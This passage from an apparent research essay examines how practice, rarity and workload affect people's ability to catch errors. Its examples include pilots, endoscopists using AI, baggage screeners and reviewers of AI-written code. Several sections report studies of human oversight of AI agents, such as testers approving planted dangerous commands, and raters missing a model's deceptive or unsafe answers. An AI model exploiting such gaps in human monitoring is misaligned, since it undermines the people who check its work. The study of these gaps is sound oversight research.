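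Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) used the same plant in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* to test how stress affects a skill that people haven't used for two weeks. Just before the final test, some of the 76 students had to do a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of two unfriendly judges. The stress did not reduce their output of purified gas, but it made them worse at a secondary task, checking and reporting the level in a tank every 50 seconds. Students who had no refresher did worse overall. A reviewer under pressure to clear a backlog might likewise keep up her output but check less well.

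### Rules that set a minimum of practice

Aviation and nuclear regulators have had to decide how much practice is enough. Gan and Gan (2026) set out the main US rules in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to normal duty. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary.

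Casner and colleagues connect some of the pilot rules to research on forgetting. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments. This difference fits what Mengelkoch and colleagues found, that cognitive skills fade faster than control of the aircraft. But their experiment tested people after only one interval, four months, so it could justify a shorter limit for instrument flying but not show whether that limit should be three, six or nine months.

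The rules also leave out most of what a forgetting model would include. A pilot who makes three landings on one day and none for the next 89 meets the same requirement as one who lands once a month, although spacing has a large effect on retention. The 90-day limit is the same for a newly qualified first officer and a captain with 15,000 hours. Regulators seem to have chosen these round numbers by judgement rather than derived them from a formula.

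The LFCM suggests that a flat retraining rule, like the 40 hours for returning reactor operators, is reasonable for long absences. Relearning can't take longer than the original learning did, so the hours needed level off as the absence grows. The contract reviewer, who first learned her job in 54 hours, would need about 23 hours to regain her earlier speed after a week away, 40 after four weeks, 48 after twelve weeks and 51 after six months. The match with the operators' 40 hours isn't meaningful, because their training takes far longer than 54 hours.

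The reactor rule counts hours and the airline rule counts repetitions, which makes a large difference for AI reviewers. The insurance reviewer works about 480 hours a quarter, so she would easily meet the reactor operators' minimum of 56 to 60 hours without seeing a single bad letter. She would fail a version of the airline rule that required three bad letters every 90 days, because she sees only about 1.2 a quarter. Her employer would have to plant roughly two more. Whether three is enough depends on how quickly her experience fades. At that rate, one a month, she would maintain 20 letters' worth of experience under the shipyard model if λ is 0.95 and four if it is 0.75.

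The three take-offs and landings required of pilots give them little practice at diagnosing a faulty altimeter. The nuclear rules partly deal with this problem by requiring operators to practise handling abnormal events as well as work hours on shift.

Minimum practice may also be a poor substitute for doing the job. Gawron describes a 1967 comparison of military pilots who had regular flying duties with others who flew only to stay proficient. The second group had more deficiencies, from take-off to landing, and those who had flown this way for two years or more did worse than those who had done so for less time. The biggest problems were in tasks that required taking in a lot of information while controlling the aircraft. The pilots with flying duties may have been better to begin with, but a gap that widens with time suggests that minimum practice slowed the decline without stopping it.

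A rule also has to track the right activity. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, as Gan and Gan recount, government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who relied on automation stayed proficient at manual flying. The FAA also had no good record of how often pilots flew manually and was poorly placed to find out. Recent manual practice was the best predictor of manual skill in *Flying the Needles*. An employer of people who review AI output could easily have a similar gap in its records, with a log of every letter each reviewer approved but no record of when she last dealt with a bad one.

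## Endoscopists and airport screeners: misses that rise without a break from work

Pilots and plant operators can go months without using some of their skills. Endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, and airport screeners, who check X-ray images of bags, search for the same things every working day. Because they have no break from this work, the LFCM predicts that they will forget nothing and slowly keep improving. Yet researchers have found that people in both jobs can start to miss more.

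### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes them. The standard measure of a doctor's skill at finding adenomas is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. AI systems can now analyse the video as she works and mark possible growths.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that automatically switched it on some days and off on others. In about the three months before, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three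 months after, on days when the AI was off, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This measures unaided detection in real patients, which is much closer than inspection time to what the insurance reviewer's employer wants to know. But it isn't a catch rate, because nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas. If 40% did, the endoscopists' catch rate fell from 71% to 56%, and their misses rose by about half.

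The depreciation model from the shipyard studies can predict some loss here, provided that only unaided examinations count as practice. After the AI arrived, 47% of the examinations in the study were unaided. If the endoscopists had previously done the same total number, all without AI, their unaided practice fell by 53%. On an 80% learning curve, their misses would rise gradually as old experience faded, eventually by about 28%, which is roughly half of the rise in the example.

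### Workload, patients and effort

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. But much of this rise came from the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for the kinds of patient that the study counted. The endoscopists' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the study's count did.

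The patients may also have been different, since many of the new ones came from waiting lists, but adjusting for age and sex left the estimated effect of AI almost unchanged. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and the endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients had fallen by five percentage points, the detection rate would have dropped by only about one point. The second group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and this would offset about half of that drop. Unrecorded differences could still matter, especially as the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

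The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the endoscopists could not choose which patients to use it on. This makes it fair to compare AI days with non-AI days, but the six-point drop comes from comparing two periods.

The results on AI days make the drop harder to interpret. With AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their rate before AI was introduced. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. The Polish data fit two explanations. If AI helped that much in Poland, something else must have lowered detection both on days with AI and on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerate AI's benefit, because doctors who use AI on some days do worse on the days without it.

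The endoscopists may also have made less effort. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't show whether they had begun to hurry. Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that doctors come to rely on AI and are less motivated and focused without it, which would be a change in effort rather than skill decay. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggested that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel.

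The drop also varied between centres. Detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre and from 29.4% to 21.0% at another, but by less than one percentage point at the third and about four at the fourth. The two centres with the largest falls had started highest, so part of the change may be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), but they were too rare for this to rule out a substantial loss.

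In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses rather than reach definitive conclusions. That seems to me an accurate description of its strength, but employers should still take the result seriously as a warning.

### Two figures can't show a curve

The 22.4% detection rate is an average over about three months, so it fits very different patterns of loss. If the endoscopists changed their habits as soon as they had AI, their detection rate may have dropped to 22.4% in the first week and stayed there. If it fell steadily from 28.4%, it must have reached about 16.4% by the end of the period, and at that rate it would hit zero about four months later. A fall to zero is absurd, but the two averages fit both patterns equally well, so any forgetting rate estimated from them depends on which curve the analyst assumes.

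Weekly detection rates would not have helped much. The four centres together did about 50 unaided examinations a week, so each rate would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

### Longer studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

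| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group showed a clear change in unaided detection between the first phase and the last. The experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a growth in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds in the first, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The estimate from Poland was 0.69, which is below that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway.

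The experienced endoscopists found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced ones did benefit, but three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian endoscopists had also stopped using AI by the time of the final comparison, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. A quick recovery through renewed practice would look the same in these averages.

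A Japanese study comes closer to the Polish arrangement. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years at one hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI. Across 4,712 patients, matched so that the two groups were similar, unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved even without AI. If alternating between aided and unaided work steadily wore away skill, three years should have produced a larger loss than three months.

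That result also has weaknesses. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that all the data came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different problem with the Japanese data. Endoscopists found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double that in the rooms with AI. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. It seems surprising that this would make experts overlook half of all cancers, so unmeasured differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. Either way, the number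 of examinations in which doctors find an adenoma could hold steady while they become worse at finding dangerous growths. An employer who counts every caught error equally could similarly miss a decline in a reviewer's ability to catch serious errors.

The largest study can't show whether using AI lowers endoscopists' unaided detection rate. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 US veterans' facilities that received AI with 97 that did not. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. But the researchers had no record of which examinations used AI, so they could not calculate an unaided rate, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Yuichi Mori, who worked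 on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that confirming the effect will take more research.

### A ten-point drop in a single day

Detection can fall much faster than forgetting models predict. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* covers 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of the first three examinations of the day but only 39.9% of the fourth to seventh. Without AI, the rates were 39.4% and 40.9%.

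The fall on AI-assisted examinations was larger than the one in Poland, and it happened within a day. Forgetting can't explain it, because doctors wouldn't lose the ability to recognise an adenoma by the afternoon and regain it by the next morning. The researchers think doctors get worn down by repeated alerts and start to ignore them. The steady unaided rate is also slight evidence against the idea that a fuller schedule caused the Polish drop, although one hospital's daily pattern is a weak guide to the effects of months of heavier work.

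### Missing things because they are rare

Psychologists can produce an even larger loss by making targets rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search images of artificial baggage. When half of the bags contained a target, people missed about 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed about 30%, the fourfold rise that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rarer is called the prevalence effect.

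Forgetting can't plausibly explain this rise in misses. On an 80% learning curve, a fourfold rise would mean that people had lost about 99% of their experience during an experiment.

Rarer targets mainly change the threshold for flagging a bag. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search for rarer targets catch fewer of them but also raise fewer false alarms. People in the 2005 experiment caught 93% of targets when targets were common and 70% when they were rare. If the share of harmless bags they wrongly flagged had fallen from 10% to 1.3%, their d' (sensitivity) would have stayed at about 2.8.

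People also stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes evidence that many of the extra misses happen because searchers decide nothing is there without ever looking at the target. The insurance reviewer could make both mistakes. She could let an odd phrase go, or she could approve a letter before reaching the incorrect clause. The second mistake is a form of reduced inspection effort.

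Raising the threshold is a sensible response to rarity if the aim is simply to be right as often as possible. The threshold that gives the fewest total errors, measured in standard deviations above the average sound item, is

d'/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d'

where p is the prevalence. For a reviewer with a d' of 2.9, it is 1.45 when half of the letters are bad and about 4.1 when one in 2,000 is. At the higher threshold she would catch only about 12% of bad letters, with her skill fully intact. Her starting threshold of 1.6 makes sense at that prevalence only if missing a bad letter is more than 1,000 times as costly as wrongly flagging a sound one. That may well be true for a wrongly refused claim, but she won't act on it if her manager complains about every false alarm.

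### Trained screeners and radiologists

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that US airport screeners and radiologists also show the effect. The screener study (Wolfe et al., 2013) tested 125 new officers at the end of their training course. They searched simulated bags in five blocks. At most 5% of the bags contained a threat in the first three blocks, half did in the fourth, and threats were rare again in the fifth.

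The officers caught a larger share of threats when threats were common. They had just finished training, so years of disuse can't explain why they did worse when threats were rare.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed about 12% of the cancers.

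This is close to the test that would separate lost skill from other causes in the insurance reviewer. In the later session, the radiologists could still recognise most of the cancers that the service had missed in its daily work. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, because the radiologists also knew the session was a test and had no clinic to run. But those differences, too, would affect attention or effort rather than skill.

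The boredom people feel when watching for brief signals in a laboratory may not carry over to reviewers, because a letter stays on the screen for as long as the reviewer wants, as an X-ray or a mammogram does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older research on vigilance used signals that soon disappeared, while people in screening tasks decide for themselves when to move on.

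### Bursts of frequent targets

The prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried to remove it. Slowing people's responses did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Adding a second, frequent kind of target did not help people find the rare kind, which is discouraging for an employer who plans to seed a reviewer's work with one common type of error.

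Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer on whether it was right, raised the catch rate for rare targets. The 2013 study used the same approach in its fourth block. In the fifth, when threats were rare again, the officers did better than in the first three and were more willing to flag a bag.

Practice can also restore a forgotten skill, so a recovery alone doesn't rule out forgetting. But if a burst had restored lost skill, people should have caught more targets without wrongly flagging more harmless items. In the earlier experiments, false alarms rose along with the catch rate, as they would if the burst had mostly lowered the threshold for flagging an item.

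Those false alarms could far outnumber the extra catches. Suppose a burst undoes the insurance reviewer's raised threshold from the earlier example, returning her catch rate from 60% to 90% and her false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 5%. For every 2,000 letters, she would wrongly flag about 100 instead of 8 and catch an average of 0.3 more bad ones. That is roughly 300 extra false alarms for each additional bad letter caught. An employer might accept this if a second person can check a flagged letter in a minute, but probably not if each flag delays a payment by a week.

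It is also unclear how often to repeat the burst. The experiments show an improvement immediately afterwards but don't show that it lasts for weeks, so they can't support a monthly or quarterly schedule. If the threshold drifts back within a day or two of ordinary work, reviewers would need bursts far more often than any forgetting curve would predict.

### Threat image projection

Airports already plant known errors on a large scale. Threat image projection is software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags it, she sees a message that the threat was artificial. She also gets a message if she misses it. Each projected image gives her some practice and feedback, and adds to a record of her catch rate.

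It also raises the prevalence of threats, but probably not by enough to remove the effect. If one bag in 100 contained a projected threat, screeners would face the same prevalence as the people in the 2005 experiment who missed 30% of their targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a similar idea for mammograms and found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Screening by two people is a demanding comparison, so this result doesn't show that inserted cases are useless on their own.

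Years of projection records could show how each screener's catch rate changes, which none of these experiments did. But screeners may learn to recognise pictures that the software reuses, which would make their skill look better than it is. A fall in the catch rate could also be due to a change in prevalence rather than forgetting.

Suppose an airport cuts projected threats from one bag in 50 to one in 200 during a busy summer, and screeners then miss more of them. Each screener now goes four times as long between threats, so a forgetting model that counts only threats as practice would predict more misses too. Someone with data only on the misses could fit a plausible forgetting curve and order a course on recognising weapons.

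As with the insurance reviewer, the false-alarm rate would help show whether that was the right response. If screeners were also flagging fewer harmless bags, at least part of the problem was probably a higher threshold or less thorough searching. The airport could then restore the old rate of projected threats for a few days. If catches and false alarms both went back up straight away, the screeners probably hadn't forgotten what a weapon looks like.

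## People who review AI-written code and other AI output

Programmers who review AI-written code, like airport screeners, do the same kind of checking every working day, so the LFCM again predicts no loss of skill. An AI coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request (a proposed change to a program), and a human reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, records the date and outcome of each review, so researchers can follow the same people for months.

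### Rising approval of AI-written code

The study by Yu and colleagues covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Approvals rose between the earlier and later halves of each person's record, and rose more between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
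| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The researchers offer three explanations: justified trust, a heavier workload, and habituation, in which reviewers look less closely after many uneventful reviews. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a heavier workload.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But if the code had improved, even reviewers who read every line would have found less to comment on.

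Approval also seemed to follow the number of reviews a person had done, with the date adding almost nothing, but the data can't separate the two well. Both rise together within one person's record, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that the code was improving, which should make approval follow the date.

In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-written code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The AI-written changes also weren't getting shorter, so the rise wasn't just because reviewers had easier changes to check. Both findings are still compatible with the AI code having improved, especially since companies updated their agents during the year.

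The main gap is that nobody measured code quality or counted the bugs that reviewers missed. Excluding comment-only reviews, approvals rose from 71.4% of verdicts to 88.3%. Suppose reviewers started out catching 80% of bad changes and wrongly rejecting 10% of good ones. If their skill stayed the same, the share of bad changes must have fallen from about 27% to about 2%. If the share of bad changes stayed the same, their catch rate must have fallen from 80% to about 16%. The approval record fits both explanations equally well. Both changes may also have happened together, because better code makes failures rarer, and the prevalence effect could then lead reviewers to miss more of those that remain.

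*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same reviews by the same 400 reviewers, so although it finds the same rise in approvals, it doesn't independently confirm it. The researchers also analyzed the wording of 10,104 comments. They found no steady decline in the variety of words, in references to specific pieces of code, or in how often comments asked for something to be done, though people who skim might be expected to write vaguer or more repetitive comments. Reviewers commented less often, but the average comment stayed about the same length, at 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last.

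That is only weak evidence against habituation, since a reviewer who reads half of a change closely can still write a good comment about that half. It suggests that an employer can't detect falling scrutiny from the wording of comments and would still need seeded errors to do so.

In the follow-up, approval barely moved over the first four tenths and then climbed, and a straight line fit the whole trend better than a series of sudden jumps. The LFCM predicts that skill loss is largest at the start of a break. These reviewers had no general break from reviewing, and their behaviour changed with the work they did rather than with time away.

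*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human oversight of AI-written code increased. Among AI-written changes that projects accepted, the share that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. Both trends could be real, because Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, and a project can send more AI code to reviewers while each reviewer looks less closely. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such trends can reverse depending on the method of analysis. For example, AI-written changes get either more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on whether the person who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer.

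Some evidence supports the workload explanation. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those who had reviewed code before AI began writing it, 47% said they now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19% said less often. They also reported more pressure to review quickly and more changes that were too large. Reviewers with too much to read may miss more failures without having lost any skill, in which case a refresher course would add to their backlog without fixing the problem.

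### Approving more and interrupting more

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also approve more. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

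The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, checking fewer actions in advance doesn't necessarily mean worse oversight.

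However, an interruption isn't necessarily a caught error. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), while 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Like the approval rates on GitHub, these figures don't measure how many failures people catch.

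### Planted errors within one session

Later that year, Anthropic measured a catch rate directly for *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

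Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers who saw it early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more requests.

The models don't easily explain this drop. The testers had no break, so the LFCM predicts no loss if every request counts as practice. Counting only dangerous commands as practice doesn't explain the drop either, because each tester saw just one, early or late in the test.

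The testers' catch rate could have fallen because their threshold for refusing commands rose. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of the agent's permission requests. If the testers began by refusing 3% of safe commands and 17% of dangerous ones, their d' (sensitivity) would have been about 0.9. If they then refused only 0.5% of safe commands, with d' unchanged, their catch rate would have fallen to 5%. They could also have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands at each stage, so we can't tell which happened.

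Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people. If the dangerous command appeared after a set amount of time, the testers who had already handled 50 requests would be those who clicked fastest. Anthropic also published the result when announcing that an automated check would replace these requests by default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. Still, with a catch rate of only 13.6%, moderate flaws in the test wouldn't change the conclusion that most testers approved the command.

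If employers plant only one error per reviewer, the test can't refresh her memory before she meets the error, whereas a series of twenty bad letters would. But the test needs many reviewers, because chance could shift the result by about fifteen percentage points either way with a team of twenty, compared with about two with 1,053 testers.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted subtler errors. They had 36 people use a coding agent on six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, one task had correct code, one had a defect that an automatic check exposed, and one had a silent defect, which passed the check. People caught 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round. After seeing their results, they caught 51.4% in the second.

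The order of the tasks may also have mattered. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A few minutes' work on one correct task is hardly long enough to lose the ability to find a bug, so it seems more likely that the visible failure briefly made people more cautious. But those 11 tasks came from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others. Overall, people caught about the same share of silent defects before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after (40%).

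Advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The groups of beginners and advanced programmers were small, but practice working with agents may add little to a reviewer's ability to catch their mistakes, while knowing how to program seems to matter a good deal.

People who missed a silent defect were usually confident that their code was right, rating their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of 43 cases. They also spent less time on the task, averaging 5.8 minutes compared with 10.8 when people caught the defect, although some of the extra time probably went on fixing it.

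### Fewer corrections with AI help

The way an AI system presents its answers can make as much difference as months without practice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a system is lying. They also recorded an AI model's answer to each question to see how often humans were right where the model was wrong.

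Some raters worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification. In a third arrangement, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. The table gives scores for the majority answer of three raters and compares unaided raters with each model separately.

| | Right where the model was wrong | Right where the model was right | Right overall |
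|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | about 76% | 62.5% |
| With three answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | about 84% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | about 78% | 62.5% |
| With parts filled in by Gemini | 21.8% | about 89% | 64.5% |

An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would see almost no difference between the first two rows. But per 100 questions, unaided raters got about 13 right that Sonnet had got wrong, while raters with Sonnet's help got only about 7. The aided raters made up for most of this by getting fewer questions wrong that Sonnet had got right, but that doesn't compensate for missing more of the model's failures when the reviewer's job is to catch them.

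Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so they don't prove that the help lowered the catch rate. They do show that the catch rate can differ widely between two ways of working with no time for forgetting. At the average rate of decay that Tatel found for accuracy, the catch rate would take about five months without practice to fall from 36.7% to 20.6%. An employer who introduced a new review tool in January and tested its reviewers in June could easily mistake the tool's effect for five months of forgetting.

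Part of the difference seems to come from raters being less willing to disagree with the model. On detailed plans for an AI agent, raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, and 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. With help, they were also more accurate on the safe plans, as they would be if they had simply become less willing to call a plan unsafe.

But a threshold may not explain everything. In some cases, Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and one of the other two shown was right. On questions about deception, only 11% of the raters who picked one of the three answers chose the right one. Raters didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, and the answers were in random order, so they weren't just deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer may have looked more convincing.

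### Skill that never formed

Some reviewers may miss failures because they relied on AI while they were learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with a randomised trial. According to Anthropic, where the research took place, 52 mostly junior software engineers learned to use Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Only some had an AI assistant during the 35-minute coding task. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

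The engineers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill closest to catching an AI's mistakes. The engineers who coded by hand made more errors during the task and had to fix them, which may have given them practice that the others missed.

This is evidence that people can fail to form a skill, not that they lose one they already have. None of the engineers knew Trio beforehand, and the quiz covered what they had been doing minutes earlier, so they had little opportunity to forget anything. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "never-skilling" for a novice who never becomes good and "deskilling" for an expert who gets worse. In the LFCM, such a novice would have a small x (the amount of work done before a break). The trial can't show whether her knowledge would also fade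 faster.

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, came closer to answering that by testing people twice. They had students do three short programming tasks using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, and analysed results from 55 students. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against the web search group's 69%. Both groups then answered questions about the work from memory, immediately and again 48 hours later.

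| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Loss over 48 hours | 2 points | 1 point |

The difference between the two losses was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the gap was already present at the first test, so the ChatGPT group had learned less rather than forgotten faster. Two days is a short interval, though, and answering the questions once may have helped both groups remember. If the researchers had tested only after 48 hours, they could easily have mistaken the lower score for forgetting. An employer that first tests its reviewers after a year on the job could make the same mistake.

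A short refresher may restore a lost skill, but someone who never learned to diagnose errors needs the original training. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the seven engineers who used AI only to ask about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. The engineers chose how to use the AI, so the keener learners may have chosen to ask questions.

### How fast programmers forget code

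Reviewers of AI-written code also need to know the program that the AI is changing. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, tested a forgetting curve on this kind of knowledge. They asked 60 developers from ten open-source projects to name a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, to rate how well they still knew it. The researchers then took the dates of each person's edits from the project's records and compared the ratings with an exponential curve:

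R = e^(−t/s)

R is the share of knowledge that remains, t is the number of days since the person last worked on the file, and s is the strength of the memory, also in days. If s is 90, a developer keeps 72% of her knowledge after 30 days and 37% after 90. As in the shipyard model with a constant λ, she loses the same proportion of her remaining knowledge in every period.

The curve fitted only partly. People said they knew a file better if they had edited it on more days or written more of it themselves, and the basic formula leaves out both factors. The curve fitted well where these factors had little influence. The LFCM would account for the number of editing days better, because its forgetting rate depends on how much work someone did before the break.

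The ratings are a weak measure of knowledge, though, because people in Bailey's assembly experiment were poor judges of how much they had forgotten. To remove careless answers, Krüger and colleagues excluded people who were badly wrong about the file's length or the date of their last edit, but this may also have removed some of those who had forgotten most. They also left out anyone whose last edit was more than a year old, so the results can't show whether forgetting eventually levels off.

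Later researchers have planned tests that don't rely on self-ratings. *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) proposes an experiment in which people see the same code at different intervals. *Breaks and Code Quality* (2023) proposes to check whether developers write worse code after time away from a project. This second study would test only how well developers write code, and a developer who writes worse code after a break may still be able to spot a bug in someone else's.

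Krüger and colleagues found that developers who kept track of other people's changes to their files did not say they knew those files any better. This may be their most relevant finding for people who review AI output, because reviewing is similar to keeping track of changes. If keeping track of changes does little to maintain knowledge, someone who stops writing code and only reviews an agent's work could gradually lose their knowledge of the program even though they look at it every day. But one missing correlation among 60 people isn't strong evidence, and a careful review may teach more than a glance at a list of changes.

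Her knowledge can also go out of date even if she forgets nothing, as happened to the insurance reviewers whose letter-writing system kept changing. If an AI agent rewrites 5% of a file every week, only about half of what she remembers about the file will still be accurate after three months.

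## Software maintainers and bank clerks: learning curves when tasks differ

Wright's curve measures experience by the number of identical units produced. That works well enough for aircraft of one design, but every letter the insurance reviewer reads is different, and each new version of the AI system can make mistakes she has never seen. A learning curve for her job needs a rule for how much experience with one kind of case counts towards another. Researchers have estimated this transfer for bank clerks and programmers, whose work is also varied.

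### What one loan task teaches about another

In *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, Staats and Gino (2012) analysed two and a half years of home-loan applications at Shinsei Bank in Japan. The process had 17 stages, such as typing in an applicant's details or requesting a credit report, and the average task took under three minutes. The records cover 598,393 tasks by 111 workers. Software tended to keep each worker at one stage but sent the next free person to any stage with a backlog. Managers didn't choose who got varied work, so the workers with varied experience were probably no better to begin with.

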